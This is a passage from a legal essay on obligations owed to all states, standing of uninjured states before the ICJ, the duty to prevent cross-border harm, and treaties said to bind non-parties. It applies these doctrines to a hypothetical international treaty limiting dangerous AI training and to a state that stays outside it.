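The concept became prominent through a case about Barcelona Traction, a Canadian company that supplied electricity in Spain. A Spanish court declared the company bankrupt in 1948, and Belgium sued Spain at the ICJ, arguing that Belgians owned most of the shares. The ICJ dismissed the claim because any wrong was to the company and not to its shareholders, so only Canada could complain of it.

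In *Barcelona Traction Light and Power Company, Limited* (1970, paras. 33–34), the ICJ distinguished a state's duties about the treatment of a foreign investor, which it owes to the investor's home country, from duties it owes to the international community as a whole. All states have a legal interest in protecting the rights involved in the second kind because those rights are so important. The court's examples of the second kind were the bans on aggression and genocide and the basic rights of the human person, including protection from slavery and racial discrimination.

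The court did not need these remarks to decide the case, because Belgium's claim was about shares. Lawyers commonly read them as an attempt to make amends for dismissing Ethiopia and Liberia's case against South Africa in 1966. But in 1970 the court did not go as far as letting uninjured states sue. Later in the same judgment, it said that the worldwide human rights treaties did not entitle states to protect victims who were not their own nationals. It did not let a state sue because of a shared interest alone until 2012.

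### Duties owed to the other parties of a treaty

A treaty can create a similar duty within a smaller group. *Erga omnes and erga omnes partes obligations* (Jackson and Paddeu, 2026) defines an obligation *erga omnes partes* as one that each party to a treaty owes to all the other parties. It protects an interest the whole group shares. By contrast, if two countries promise to return each other's fugitives, each owes the duty only to the other.

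The ICJ first allowed a claim on this basis in *Belgium v. Senegal* (2012). Hissène Habré, the former dictator of Chad, had lived in Senegal since losing power in 1990. Belgium wanted him tried for torture, and the Convention against Torture requires its parties to prosecute suspects on their territory or extradite them. Belgium claimed a special interest because it had asked for Habré's extradition, but the ICJ held that it did not need one. All parties to the Convention have an interest in preventing torturers from escaping trial, so any of them could demand that Senegal comply.

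In 2019 The Gambia, a small West African country, accused Myanmar of genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. The alleged victims were not Gambian nationals. Myanmar told the ICJ that only a specially affected state could sue, and that the natural candidate was Bangladesh, which borders Myanmar and had taken in many of the alleged victims. But Bangladesh had made a reservation to the clause of the Genocide Convention that gives the ICJ jurisdiction. Myanmar argued that this reservation prevented Bangladesh from suing and that no uninjured state could sue in its place.

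In *Application of the Genocide Convention* (2022), the ICJ rejected these arguments by 15 votes to 1. It held that any party to the Convention could bring a claim without showing a special interest, whatever the victims' nationality. Judge Xue dissented because she did not think a shared interest in preventing genocide was enough to give every party the right to sue.

The ICJ enlarged the group of states that could complain, but it did not impose the treaties in question on any new state, because Senegal and Myanmar had both ratified them.

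### What an uninjured state may demand

The International Law Commission's *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) set out what follows when a state breaks international law. They are not a treaty, but the ICJ treats many of them as customary law. Article 48 allows an uninjured state to make a claim against the wrongdoer if the duty breached was owed to the international community as a whole, or if it was owed to a group that includes the claiming state and protects a collective interest of that group.

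The complaining state may demand that the wrongdoer stop the breach and give assurances that it will not repeat it. It may also demand reparation for the injured state or for the people whom the duty protects. It cannot claim compensation for itself. The ICJ repeated this limit in its 2025 opinion on climate change.

In 2001 the Commission called the right to demand reparation on behalf of others "a measure of progressive development", meaning that it went somewhat beyond existing law. States then made almost no use of it. *Reparation for the Rohingya* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) reports that the ICJ first ordered such reparation on 19 November 2026, in *The Gambia v. Myanmar*. The court found that Myanmar had committed genocide and ordered it to let displaced Rohingya return safely and to compensate them, in an amount the court will set later. The Gambia itself will receive nothing. It had also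 asked the court to order Myanmar to grant citizenship to all Rohingya, but the judges thought this went too far.

Article 42 of the Commission's Articles treats every state to which a duty is owed as injured when a breach radically changes the position of them all. The Commission gives disarmament treaties as an example, because each party gives up its weapons on the understanding that the rest will too. An AI treaty could work the same way. If one party secretly trained a forbidden system, each of the others might claim to be injured and entitled to the full set of remedies. But this would not help them against a state that had never joined the treaty.

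### Countermeasures by third states

A countermeasure is a normally unlawful act, such as suspending a trade agreement, that the law permits because it responds to another state's breach and aims to end it. It must be proportionate and may not involve military force. An injured state may take countermeasures, but lawyers disagree about whether an uninjured state may do so when the wrongdoer owed its duty to the international community as a whole.

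James Crawford, who led the International Law Commission's work on state responsibility, supported allowing states to take countermeasures against breaches that had not injured them. In 2000 the Commission provisionally adopted a text that allowed this, but several influential governments objected strongly. The Commission then settled on Article 54, which preserves the right of uninjured states to take "lawful measures" but leaves open whether countermeasures are lawful.

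The Commission thought there was too little practice to recognise a clear right. One of its examples was the American response to apartheid. In 1986 Congress suspended the landing rights of South Africa's national airline with immediate effect, although an aviation agreement between the two countries did not allow such a quick suspension.

Opponents of third-party countermeasures fear that powerful states will decide for themselves which states have broken the law and then punish them. Weak states can rarely do the same to strong ones, which is one reason many developing countries object to unilateral sanctions. Supporters answer that a government that abuses only its own population injures no other state, so no state could take countermeasures against it unless uninjured states were allowed to. That is a strong reason to permit third-party countermeasures, but it does not remove the danger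 that states will misuse them.

State practice on third-party countermeasures has grown since 2001. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the European Union, the United States and their allies froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. Many lawyers who defend the freeze describe it as a third-party countermeasure. It is therefore hard to argue that the law clearly forbids such measures. But most of the governments involved were Western, and they seldom justified the freeze as a countermeasure, so it is weak evidence that states in general accept a right to take such measures.

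### Judge Tladi's criticism

Some rules that are not peremptory also create obligations erga omnes. In its climate opinion, the ICJ said that states owe all other states the customary duty to prevent significant harm to the climate system. Since the court did not call that duty peremptory, a state could in principle still be a persistent objector to it.

The ICJ has not always clearly separated obligations erga omnes from peremptory norms. In 2004 it advised that Israel had breached obligations erga omnes by building a wall in occupied Palestinian territory, and that all states had a duty not to recognise the resulting situation as lawful or help to maintain it. In the International Law Commission's scheme, these duties arise from serious breaches of peremptory norms. Judge Rosalyn Higgins objected that the passage on obligations erga omnes in *Barcelona Traction* was about who may bring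 a claim, not about imposing duties on other states.

In a 2025 declaration attached to the climate opinion, Dire Tladi, now a judge of the ICJ, criticised the court for blurring the two concepts. *Legal consequences of breaches of peremptory norms* suggests a way to read the ICJ's opinions that avoids the confusion.

The distinction matters to a state that rejects a rule. Almost any rule about a global danger protects an interest that all states share. If courts treated every such rule as peremptory, a persistent objector would lose its exemption merely because the subject mattered to all states.

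### Consent to a court's jurisdiction

A state that is entitled to complain still needs a court that can hear the case. The ICJ can decide a dispute only if both sides have accepted its jurisdiction. They may do this through a clause in a treaty, as Myanmar and The Gambia did in the Genocide Convention, or by a general declaration covering future disputes. They may also agree to submit a particular dispute, as France and Turkey did when they took the *Lotus* case to the ICJ's predecessor.

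The *East Timor* case (1995) shows how strictly the ICJ applies the requirement that states consent to its jurisdiction. Indonesia had invaded East Timor, a Portuguese colony, in 1975. In 1989 Australia made a treaty with Indonesia about oil and gas under the sea between East Timor and Australia. Portugal sued Australia, arguing that the treaty violated the East Timorese people's right to self-determination. The ICJ agreed that states owe it to the international community as a whole to respect this right. But it could not judge Australia's conduct without first deciding whether Indonesia's presence in East Timor was lawful, and Indonesia had not accepted its jurisdiction. The court therefore declined to decide the case, although Portugal and Australia had both accepted its jurisdiction.

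The ICJ needs a state's consent to hear a case against it, even when the norm at issue is peremptory. In 2002 the Democratic Republic of the Congo sued Rwanda over the war on Congolese territory, in the *Armed Activities* case. Rwanda had joined the Genocide Convention with a reservation that excluded the ICJ's jurisdiction. The Congo argued that the reservation was invalid because the ban on genocide is peremptory. In 2006 the ICJ accepted that the ban is peremptory but held that this did not give it jurisdiction. Rwanda was still bound not to commit genocide, but the Congo could not bring its accusation before that court.

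Most claims by uninjured states rely on treaties. Jackson and Paddeu found only one ICJ case based even partly on customary duties owed to all states, Nicaragua's suit against Germany over the occupied Palestinian territory. They think this is probably because treaties often contain clauses giving the court jurisdiction, and custom has no equivalent.

### Who could sue an AI holdout

Suppose a leading AI power stays outside the treaty and trains a model above the danger threshold. If the ban exists only in the treaty, nobody can sue that power for breaching the ban.

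But if the ban had become custom and the AI power had no exemption, the ICJ would probably regard the duty as owed to all states because every state has an interest in what the rule protects, the same reason it gave about the climate. Any state, even one that had not joined the treaty, could then demand that the AI power stop the training. If an AI system had already caused damage abroad, the countries it harmed could also claim compensation for themselves.

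States seeking to enforce these obligations against the United States or China would struggle to find a court. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction in the 1980s, after Nicaragua sued it for supporting rebels there, and China has no such acceptance in force. Both also exclude the court's jurisdiction under the Genocide Convention. National courts would seldom be an alternative, because a foreign state is usually immune from suit for its official acts.

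The small state with one large data centre might be easier to sue. If it had made a general declaration accepting the ICJ's jurisdiction, another state that had made one could sue it, unless an exception in either declaration excluded the dispute. Even then, the case might fail on procedural grounds, as the Marshall Islands' suits against nuclear-armed states did in 2016.

The parties could try suing a country that sells advanced chips to the holdout. If the seller had promised in the treaty not to supply non-parties, the ICJ could decide whether the seller had broken that promise without ruling on the holdout's conduct. But if the only complaint was that the seller had helped the holdout break customary law, the court would first have to decide whether the holdout had broken it. *East Timor* suggests that the court would not do so without the holdout's consent.

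The UN General Assembly could ask the ICJ, without the holdout's consent, for an advisory opinion on whether custom forbids the training. The opinion would not be binding, but it would be useful to governments considering countermeasures, which they can take without going to court but at their own risk. If they suspended a trade agreement with the holdout and the ban turned out never to have bound it, they would themselves be in breach of international law.

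## Common concern of humankind and the duty to prevent serious harm

A state that rejects a ban on dangerous AI training may still have a duty to stop its companies' AI from harming other countries. Customary international law requires every state to make a serious effort to prevent activities on its territory from causing significant harm abroad, whether or not it has joined a treaty on the subject. Lawyers often discuss this duty together with the idea that some dangers are a common concern of humankind. That idea helps explain why outsiders may take an interest in what happens inside a state, but it is much less clearly binding.

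### Common concern

In 1988 Malta asked the UN General Assembly to declare the climate part of the common heritage of mankind, the status that the Law of the Sea Convention gives to deep seabed minerals. The Assembly chose a weaker phrase in Resolution 43/53, recognising climate change as a common concern, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025) recounts.

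The term "common concern of humankind" describes a problem and does not change who owns the resources involved. A forest in Brazil remains Brazilian even if its destruction concerns everyone. Common heritage, by contrast, applies to resources that belong to no state, and requires states to manage them jointly and share the benefits. The 1992 conventions on climate change and biological diversity both use the phrase "common concern of humankind", and the biodiversity convention also reaffirms that states have sovereign rights over their own biological resources. The phrase is in the preamble of both treaties, and a preamble helps to interpret a treaty but does not normally create duties.

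The International Law Commission was cautious about calling the degradation of the atmosphere a common concern of humankind. Its rapporteur on the atmosphere, Shinya Murase, proposed the phrase in 2015, but the Commission thought its legal consequences were unclear and substituted "a pressing concern of the international community as a whole". The Commission restored "common concern of humankind" in its final guidelines of 2021, but only in the preamble. A separate guideline sets out the duty to protect the atmosphere with due diligence.

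On a modest reading, calling something a common concern means only that it is no longer a purely domestic matter, so a government cannot dismiss foreign criticism of its emissions as nobody else's business. Thomas Cottier, a Swiss scholar of international economic law, argues for a much stronger reading in *The Prospects of Common Concern of Humankind in International Law* (2021), which he edited. In his view, states have a duty to cooperate on a common concern, to act on it at home even before others agree, and to respond to states that do not do their part, with trade measures if necessary.

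On Cottier's reading, other states would have a duty to put pressure on a holdout. But the modest reading is the safer account of the law, because Cottier is describing a principle that is still developing, and there is little evidence that states accept it as law. In its 2025 climate opinion, the International Court of Justice called climate change a common concern and said that cooperation was not a matter of choice. However, it based the duty to cooperate on the UN Charter and state practice, and it did not tell states to penalise those that fail to cooperate.

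### The duty to prevent cross-border harm

The duty to prevent serious harm does bind states. It began with a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, whose sulphur dioxide drifted south and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. Canada and the United States took the dispute to arbitration, and in 1941 the tribunal held that no state may let its territory be used in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if the evidence of injury is clear and convincing. The tribunal found little international precedent, so it drew on US Supreme Court decisions in disputes between American states. It ordered controls on the smelter's emissions but did not close it.

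The ICJ stated the principle more broadly in the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), after mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships and killed many of their crew. The court did not establish who had laid the mines, but it found that Albania must have known about them and should have warned approaching ships. It held that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate other states' rights. In its 1996 nuclear weapons opinion, it added that states must ensure that activities under their control respect the environment of other states and of areas beyond any state's control.

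This duty requires due diligence, which means a state must use all the means reasonably available to it to prevent serious harm. A state that does so does not breach the duty even if the harm occurs.

*Pulp Mills* (2010) shows what the duty means in practice. Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorised two pulp mills on the river between them. The ICJ held that general international law requires an environmental impact assessment when a planned industrial activity may do significant harm across a border. It found that Uruguay had broken its treaty duty to notify Argentina in time, but that Argentina had not proved unlawful pollution. The court refused to shift the burden of proof to Uruguay or to order the removal of the one mill that had been built.

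### The climate opinion of July 2025

In 2023, after a campaign that began with young people in the Pacific islands, the General Assembly asked the ICJ what international law requires of states on climate change. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 96 states and 11 international organisations spoke at the hearings. The court gave its unanimous opinion on 23 July 2025.

The International Court of Justice relied on its 1996 opinion to hold that the duty to prevent harm extends to global environmental problems. Some states had argued that the duty covers only direct damage from one country to another, like the fumes from Trail, whereas climate change results from everyone's combined emissions. The court added that a state must consider the cumulative effect of its emissions even if its own share would do little harm alone.

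Other states argued that the climate treaties, as a carefully negotiated compromise, had displaced custom on the subject. The court found no conflict between the treaties and custom, and no sign that the parties had meant the treaties to replace custom.

The court said that due diligence requires a state to regulate both public and private emitters by law and to enforce those laws. The state must also seek out scientific information, assess the risks of important projects and, where necessary, notify and consult other states. It may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason for delay. Rich and capable states must do more, but poor states have no general exemption. For the climate the standard is "stringent", because the science has "indisputably established" the risk.

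In paragraphs 309 to 315 the court said that states outside the climate treaties have the same customary duties as other states. If a party complies fully and in good faith with the treaties, this suggests that it substantially complies with custom too, though the treaties do not cover all its customary duties. A non-party may be able to meet its duties by cooperating with the parties in a way equivalent to membership. If it does not cooperate in this way, it has "the full burden of demonstrating" that its policies conform to custom.

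This allocation of the burden of proof is the most striking part of the opinion for a state that rejects a treaty. Normally a state that alleges a breach must prove it, as Argentina had to in *Pulp Mills*, and the court cited no earlier case for treating a non-party differently. The allocation is also arguably in tension with the rule that a treaty cannot impose duties on states that have not joined it. The best defence is that the court used the treaties only as evidence of what a serious effort looks like. A judge may use a medical association's guidelines in the same way to decide whether a doctor was negligent, even if the doctor never joined the association.

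The court also said that states do not have to conclude treaties, but must try in good faith to find suitable forms of collective action. In *When Custom Binds All States* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Markus Gehring doubts that a state outside the climate treaties could comply with custom without at least cooperating closely with the parties. He notes that the court did not say whether leaving the treaties might itself breach the duty to cooperate.

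The opinion is not binding, but it has some political support. The International Bar Association's *Climate crisis* reported that the General Assembly adopted a resolution in May 2026 to put the opinion into effect.

### The United States and the climate treaties

The court counted three climate treaties: the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the 1997 Kyoto Protocol and the 2015 Paris Agreement. The US Senate approved the Framework Convention in 1992 without opposition. No president has asked it to approve the Kyoto Protocol. The United States left the Paris Agreement during President Trump's first administration and rejoined under President Biden in February 2021. Its second withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program.

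In January 2026 President Trump also ordered withdrawal from the Framework Convention. The United States was the first country to announce that it wanted to leave, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A*. The United Nations' formal notice to the other parties, *United States of America* (2026), dates the withdrawal to 27 February 2026, with effect from 27 February 2027. In December 2026 the United States is therefore still a party, but it has not behaved like one. In 2025 it stayed away from key meetings and failed to submit a mandatory report on its emissions, according to Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal*.

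The court's remarks about non-parties already apply to the United States, because they cover any state outside "one or more" of the three treaties. The United States isn't cooperating in a way equivalent to membership, so under the court's approach it would have to show that its policies meet the customary standard. It could hardly claim to be a persistent objector to the duty itself, because it relied on that duty to win the *Trail Smelter* case. It could still dispute how the duty applies to the climate, and no court currently has jurisdiction to make it answer.

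### Pollution from seabed mining

The same reasoning applies to the American plan to license mining of the international seabed. Mathlouthi argues that the Law of the Sea Convention's environmental duties can be separated from its rules about who may mine. On this view, customary law requires the United States to exercise due diligence against pollution and to assess the environmental impact before mining begins. The evidence for this includes American practice and the 1958 Convention on the High Seas, which the United States has ratified.

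Article 209(2) requires parties to adopt pollution laws at least as effective as the international rules for seabed mining. Mathlouthi accepts that this provision does not bind the United States, but treats it as evidence of what due diligence requires, which is close to how the ICJ used the climate treaties.

This argument is stronger than the claim that custom forbids the mining altogether, because it does not depend on whether the common heritage principle has become custom or whether the United States validly objected to it. Mining also stirs up plumes of sediment that can carry harm far beyond the area the United States has licensed. However, a mining company could comply with all these duties and still take the minerals.

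### Must states already regulate the risk of extinction from AI?

Druzin and colleagues argue that international law already requires states to regulate the risk that AI could cause human extinction. In their view, the precautionary principle and the human right to life together oblige states to act against grave threats, even uncertain ones.

They cite treaties on chemicals and biotechnology, trade rules on food safety and decisions of the European Union's courts to show that precaution extends beyond the environment. They also cite authorities against this view. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst thinks the principle is still confined to the environment in general international law, and the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body said in 1998 that outside that field the principle had yet to receive "authoritative formulation".

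They also acknowledge that precaution may permit states to act without requiring them to. James Crawford, for example, described it as a justification for regulating before the evidence is clear. Against this weaker view, they cite a 2011 opinion in which the law of the sea tribunal's seabed chamber held that a state fails to exercise due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks".

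The International Court of Justice's climate opinion, which came out a few months after Druzin and colleagues' paper, supports them only in part. The court endorsed the seabed chamber's statement, but treated precaution as a guide to interpreting and applying other rules. On that view, precaution determines how early a state should act on a duty it already has, so Druzin and colleagues need another rule to establish the duty.

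The duty to prevent cross-border harm is one rule that might cover dangerous AI. The ICJ's recent statements of it concern harm to the environment, and an AI system that killed people through cyberattacks on hospitals might not harm the environment. But *Corfu Channel* did not concern the environment, and the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing harm from hazardous activities also cover harm to people and property. The articles include activities with a low probability of causing disastrous harm, which is how many researchers describe the danger from AI. They apply only to harm from an activity's "physical consequences", so lawyers could dispute whether they cover damage done through computer networks. They would more clearly cover an AI system that helped to release a pathogen.

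Druzin and colleagues rely instead on the right to life, which they regard as both customary law and part of human rights treaties. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, holds that states must respond to reasonably foreseeable threats to life even if nobody has died yet. The European Court of Human Rights has applied a similar duty to dangerous activities such as running a rubbish tip. These treaties impose no direct duties on private companies but require governments to regulate them.

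The precedents are less favourable than the paper suggests. The Human Rights Committee endorsed precaution on the environment and climate change. In *Billy v. Australia* (2022), it considered a danger from rising seas ten to fifteen years ahead, but did not find that Australia had violated the right to life, because there was still time to protect the islanders. In the leading European case, *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), experts had warned the authorities of the danger two years before a methane explosion at a rubbish tip buried nearby homes. Scientists did not dispute the existence of the danger in either case.

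Extinction would kill a government's own population too, so the government could not validly object that it owes human rights duties mainly to people under its own jurisdiction.

Researchers' disagreement about AI limits what follows from the argument but does not defeat it. According to the International Court of Justice, the effort required of states rises with both the probability and the seriousness of the harm. Extinction is the most serious harm possible, but its probability is disputed, whereas the court demanded a stringent standard for the climate because the science was settled. Even so, plausible evidence of a catastrophic danger is enough to require a government to investigate it and take reasonable precautions. The United States and China would find it hard to deny that such evidence exists, since both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised the potential for catastrophic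 harm.

The paper also suggests, more ambitiously, that developers should have to prove an AI product is safe before selling it. Druzin and colleagues call this logical, because developers know most about their products, but concede that reversing the burden of proof does not yet have enough international support. The ICJ's refusal to reverse the burden in *Pulp Mills* also counts against the proposal. The paper's main conclusion, that states may not simply ignore the risk of extinction, is persuasive. Druzin and colleagues deliberately leave open what form regulation should take.

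### What the duty would require of an AI holdout

Suppose that, in the test case, a leading AI power stays outside the treaty and its companies plan to train a model above the danger threshold. If the duty to prevent harm applies to AI, the government would have to make sure someone assesses the danger before training starts. Customary law does not prescribe what the assessment must cover, but one that ignored loss of control or theft of the model would be hard to call diligent.

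If the assessment showed a risk of significant harm abroad, the government would have to notify the states likely to be affected and consult them in good faith. For an extinction risk, that means every state. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, the government should wait up to six months for their replies before authorising the activity. It may withhold information that is vital to national security or that would reveal industrial secrets, and an AI power would probably use this exception often. The articles are not a treaty, and not all of these details are customary law.

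The government would also need effective safeguards, which might include licences for the largest training runs, inspections, security against theft and a legal power to stop a run that goes wrong. It could not excuse itself by pointing out that a private company trained the model. The ICJ said in its climate opinion, quoted in ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change*, that a state may be responsible if it fails to regulate private emitters.

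The treaty could influence what counts as diligence. If 150 states required certain tests before training, the AI power would struggle to explain why its companies did none of them. Other states might go further and argue, by analogy with the climate opinion, that the AI power must prove its own precautions are as good. That analogy would be weaker than it looks, because nearly every state had joined the main climate treaties and the danger was not in dispute. The AI power could also answer that its safeguards make a ban unnecessary.

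The duty would not normally stop the training. Due diligence requires a state to try to prevent harm, but not to succeed, and lets it choose its own methods. Under the 2001 articles, if the states consult and fail to agree, the state where the activity takes place may still authorise it, provided that it takes the others' interests into account. The smelter at Trail and the mill in Uruguay both kept operating.

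The answer could change if tests showed that a planned model would probably escape its developers' control, and if no available safeguard could prevent this. The only diligent course might then be to forbid that training run. That prohibition would still be narrower than the treaty's ban, which applies above the threshold whether or not anyone has shown that a particular model is dangerous. The government would also be the first to judge the evidence, and other states might have no court in which to challenge that judgement.

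A small state with one large data centre would have the same duty, but fewer experts and less money to carry it out. The law makes some allowance for that when judging the state's efforts. The allowance would be hard to extend, though, to a state that had invited in a foreign company whose work it knew it could not supervise, because refusing permission would have met the duty and required little money or expertise.

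## Treaties said to bind outsiders

In its climate opinion, the ICJ treated widely ratified treaties as evidence of what customary law requires of states that have not joined them. Some lawyers go further and argue that certain treaties bind outsiders directly. Their usual examples are treaties that settle the status of a place, such as Antarctica, or create a worldwide institution, such as the UN.

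### What a non-party can accept

Under Article 35 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a non-party takes on a duty only by expressly accepting it in writing. The Permanent Court of International Justice had applied much the same rule in 1932, in a dispute over customs-free zones on the French side of the border near Geneva. The zones dated from treaties of 1815 and 1816. In an article of the 1919 Treaty of Versailles, the Allied powers and Germany declared them out of date, and France wanted to abolish them. Switzerland had not signed that treaty. It had told France in writing that it accepted what the article said about the neutrality of Savoy but had reservations about the zones. The court held that the article bound Switzerland only as far as Switzerland had accepted it, so the zones survived.

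Outside states can acquire rights under a treaty more easily than obligations, because Article 36 presumes their assent, but they must follow the conditions attached to any right they use. *The Law of the Sea Convention and Third States* examines whether the United States and 22 other countries that declined to sign the Law of the Sea Convention in December 1982 could still claim its rights of passage through straits. Under Article 36, they would have had to show that the parties meant to give those rights to outsiders, but many negotiators regarded the Convention as a package that no state could accept in part. The United States avoided the problem by arguing that the rules on navigation were already customary law.

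Article 37 makes duties harder to undo than rights. A non-party that has accepted a duty needs the parties' consent to drop it, unless they have agreed otherwise. The parties can usually withdraw a right they gave a non-party, unless they meant it to be permanent. If a state that stayed out of an AI treaty accepted one of its clauses in writing, such as a duty to report accidents, it could not later drop that duty on its own.

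Under Article 38, a treaty rule may also reach a non-party as custom, in which case a persistent objector can still be exempt.

### The classic examples

None of these articles mentions objective regimes, which are arrangements that some states make by treaty and that their supporters say have legal effect for all states.

The Åland Islands lie in the Baltic between Sweden and Finland. After the Crimean War, Russia, which then ruled them, promised Britain and France in a treaty of 1856 not to fortify them. Finland became independent in 1917 and claimed the islands. Sweden had never joined the treaty but wanted the promise kept. In 1920 a committee of jurists advised the League of Nations that the powers had given the islands an objective status, which meant that any state holding them had to leave them unfortified. In the committee's view, Sweden could insist on this as a directly interested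 neighbour unless the parties cancelled the treaty.

The advice soon lost its importance, because ten states, including Finland and Sweden, made a new treaty on the islands in 1921. Soviet Russia, which had not been invited to the negotiations, refused to recognise the treaty and was not bound by it. Finland made a separate agreement with the Soviet Union in 1940.

It is harder to explain why Finland would have inherited Russia's promise. In comments published in 1967 by the Asian-African Legal Consultative Committee, the Thai jurist Sompong Sucharitkul argued that a change of sovereignty should never be an exception to the rule protecting non-parties. In 1997, however, in a case between Hungary and Slovakia about dams on the Danube, the ICJ held that treaties of a territorial character bind successor states under customary international law. That rule can explain Finland's position without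 a special doctrine of objective regimes.

Treaties on international canals mostly gave outsiders rights. In the Constantinople Convention of 1888, nine powers agreed to keep the Suez Canal open to every country's ships in peace and war. The burden fell on whoever controlled the canal. Egypt, which had been part of the Ottoman Empire in 1888, refused passage to Israeli ships after 1948 and claimed a right of self-defence. When Egypt nationalised the canal in 1956, it did not deny that the Convention applied to it, and in 1957 it formally declared that it would respect the Convention. Egypt was therefore bound by its own declaration as well as by any territorial regime it had inherited.

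Ships from non-parties must pay tolls and obey navigation rules in the Panama Canal, but these are conditions of using it, so a country that sends no ships through owes nothing. In 1977 the United States and Panama invited all other states to join a protocol promising to respect the canal's neutrality. They would hardly have needed the protocol if their own treaty already bound everyone.

The UN is a stronger example. In September 1948, gunmen in Jerusalem killed Folke Bernadotte, the UN's mediator in Palestine. The General Assembly asked the ICJ whether the organisation could bring an international claim against the responsible government. Israel was not yet a member. In *Reparation for Injuries* (1949), the court said that fifty states, representing "the vast majority of the members of the international community", had the power to create an organisation with objective legal personality.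 The UN could therefore bring claims against non-members. Judge Krylov, who dissented in part, thought non-members could not ignore the UN's existence but would owe it duties only if they made an agreement with it. Israel joined the UN a month after the opinion and paid it about $55,000 in 1950.

The court's conclusion about non-members cannot be explained by any agreement Israel made, but the conclusion was narrow. General international law already required governments to protect foreign officials, and the court recognised a new claimant for a breach of that duty. It did not suggest that the UN's founders could write new rules of conduct for non-members.

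Twelve states made the Antarctic Treaty in 1959. They banned military activity on the continent, guaranteed freedom of scientific research and put territorial claims on hold. From 1982 Malaysia's government attacked the arrangement at the UN as a private club and argued that Antarctica should be managed for all humankind. Malaysia objected to who made the decisions but did not claim a right to build military bases there, and it joined the treaty in 2011. Pakistan opened a station in Antarctica in 1991, two decades before it joined, but it was a research station, which the treaty permits. No outsider has tried to fortify the continent, so courts and other governments have not had occasion to say whether the treaty forbids outsiders from doing so.

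### Waldock's proposal

In 1964 Humphrey Waldock, the British jurist drafting the law of treaties for the International Law Commission, proposed an article on objective regimes, which are created by treaties whose parties mean to establish general rights and duties over a particular territory, waterway or area of sea in the general interest. Every state with authority over the place would have to be a party or consent. Other states would have a set period after the treaty's registration to object, and any that did not would count as having accepted it.

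Waldock wanted to bring such treaties into general law without waiting for custom to form. He was mainly concerned with treaties that kept the peace, and he thought it would be unacceptable for a non-party to treat Antarctica as ownerless land.

The International Law Commission's *Compte rendu analytique de la 739e séance* (1964) records that most of his colleagues wanted to delete the article. Eduardo Jiménez de Aréchaga of Uruguay objected that foreign ministries would have to study every treaty made by other countries and protest in time, or risk being bound. He also feared that groups of states, above all the great powers, would acquire a kind of legislative power over the rest. He said nearly all the examples in the leading textbooks came from the nineteenth-century Concert of Europe, when a few powers settled other countries' affairs. Abdul Hakim Tabibi of Afghanistan added that officials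 already struggled to keep up with the many documents from international organisations, so they might miss a new treaty.

Waldock replied that these criticisms were exaggerated because his article imposed nothing without consent. José María Ruda of Argentina pointed out that if consent was the basis, the article was only a special case of the rules on non-parties accepting duties and rights, and the Commission did not need it. Waldock conceded that the rest of the draft would cover much of what his article did, but not treaties that demilitarised or neutralised territory. He was prepared to leave those to state practice and custom.

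The International Law Commission's *855th Meeting* (1966) recorded that the Commission had left out objective regimes because they would take it too far into a complicated subject that involved other branches of law. That was true, but the 1964 debate shows that fear of the great powers mattered at least as much. Rozakis (1975), in *Treaties and Third States*, describes a wider divide between Western lawyers, who were trying to loosen the requirement of consent, and the new and socialist states. The 1964 debate fits this divide only roughly, since Erik Castrén, from Finland, also leaned towards deletion.

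### Legislation, acquiescence or custom

Ruda set out three possible reasons why an objective regime might bind an outsider: the treaty is partly legislative, the regime has become custom, or the outsider has consented.

Shabtai Rosenne of Israel came closest to defending the legislative explanation. He thought that existing law allowed states to create a situation by treaty that was valid against everyone, and that international life needed this. He observed that parliaments regularly make laws for minorities, and that people do not usually regard this as imposing the majority's will. The comparison overlooks the fact that parliaments are elected by the people they govern, while a group of treaty parties is not. *International Treaties and Third States* (1985) makes the basic objection that states are legally equal, so some of them cannot prescribe rules for others by treaty. But even Jiménez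 de Aréchaga allowed an exception for rare cases in which the parties represented the great majority of the international community, as they did when they wrote the UN Charter.

Acquiescence explains the Antarctic case more easily. Governments knew about the treaty and had decades to reject the ban on military activity, but did not. Acquiescence also fits the canals, since shipping nations used them on the published terms. But silence does not always mean agreement. Ángel Modesto Paredes of Ecuador pointed out in the 1964 debate that a state may stay silent because it does not know what the others have agreed.

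Herbert Briggs, the American who was chairing the 1964 meeting, was inclined to base objective regimes on custom, even if they began in a treaty. A later chapter, *Treaties Establishing Objective Regimes*, argues instead that such treaties can affect non-parties without reflecting custom. Once a matter is regulated for everyone, it argues, outsiders lose their former freedom to act on it, although they never acquire the same status as parties. This describes what supporters think has happened in Antarctica, but it does not explain why the parties were entitled to take away other states' freedom.

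A decisive example would be a state that was bound by a regime even though it had rejected it in time, had no relevant treaty duty and was not covered by custom. None of the classic examples meets all these conditions. Soviet Russia rejected the 1921 treaty on the Åland Islands but later made its own agreement. Malaysia never tested the ban on bases. Apart from duties that arise through acquiescence or custom, the doctrine creates very few.

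Treaty parties can still settle matters within their own authority. Antonio de Luna of Spain gave the example of a state that cedes territory to another. It would be absurd for a third country to insist that the first state was still responsible for the territory. Milan Bartoš of Yugoslavia argued similarly that the states along the Danube could regulate navigation on it, and that others had to accept their rules. Outsiders must respect such arrangements, like a border agreed between two neighbours, because the parties had the right to make them. The *Reparation* opinion adds that a very large majority of states can create an institution whose existence outsiders cannot deny.

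### Making it costly to stay out

Treaty parties have had more success against outsiders without trying to bind them. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. It entered into force in 1989 with 29 countries and the European Economic Community, which together accounted for about 82 per cent of world consumption of these chemicals.

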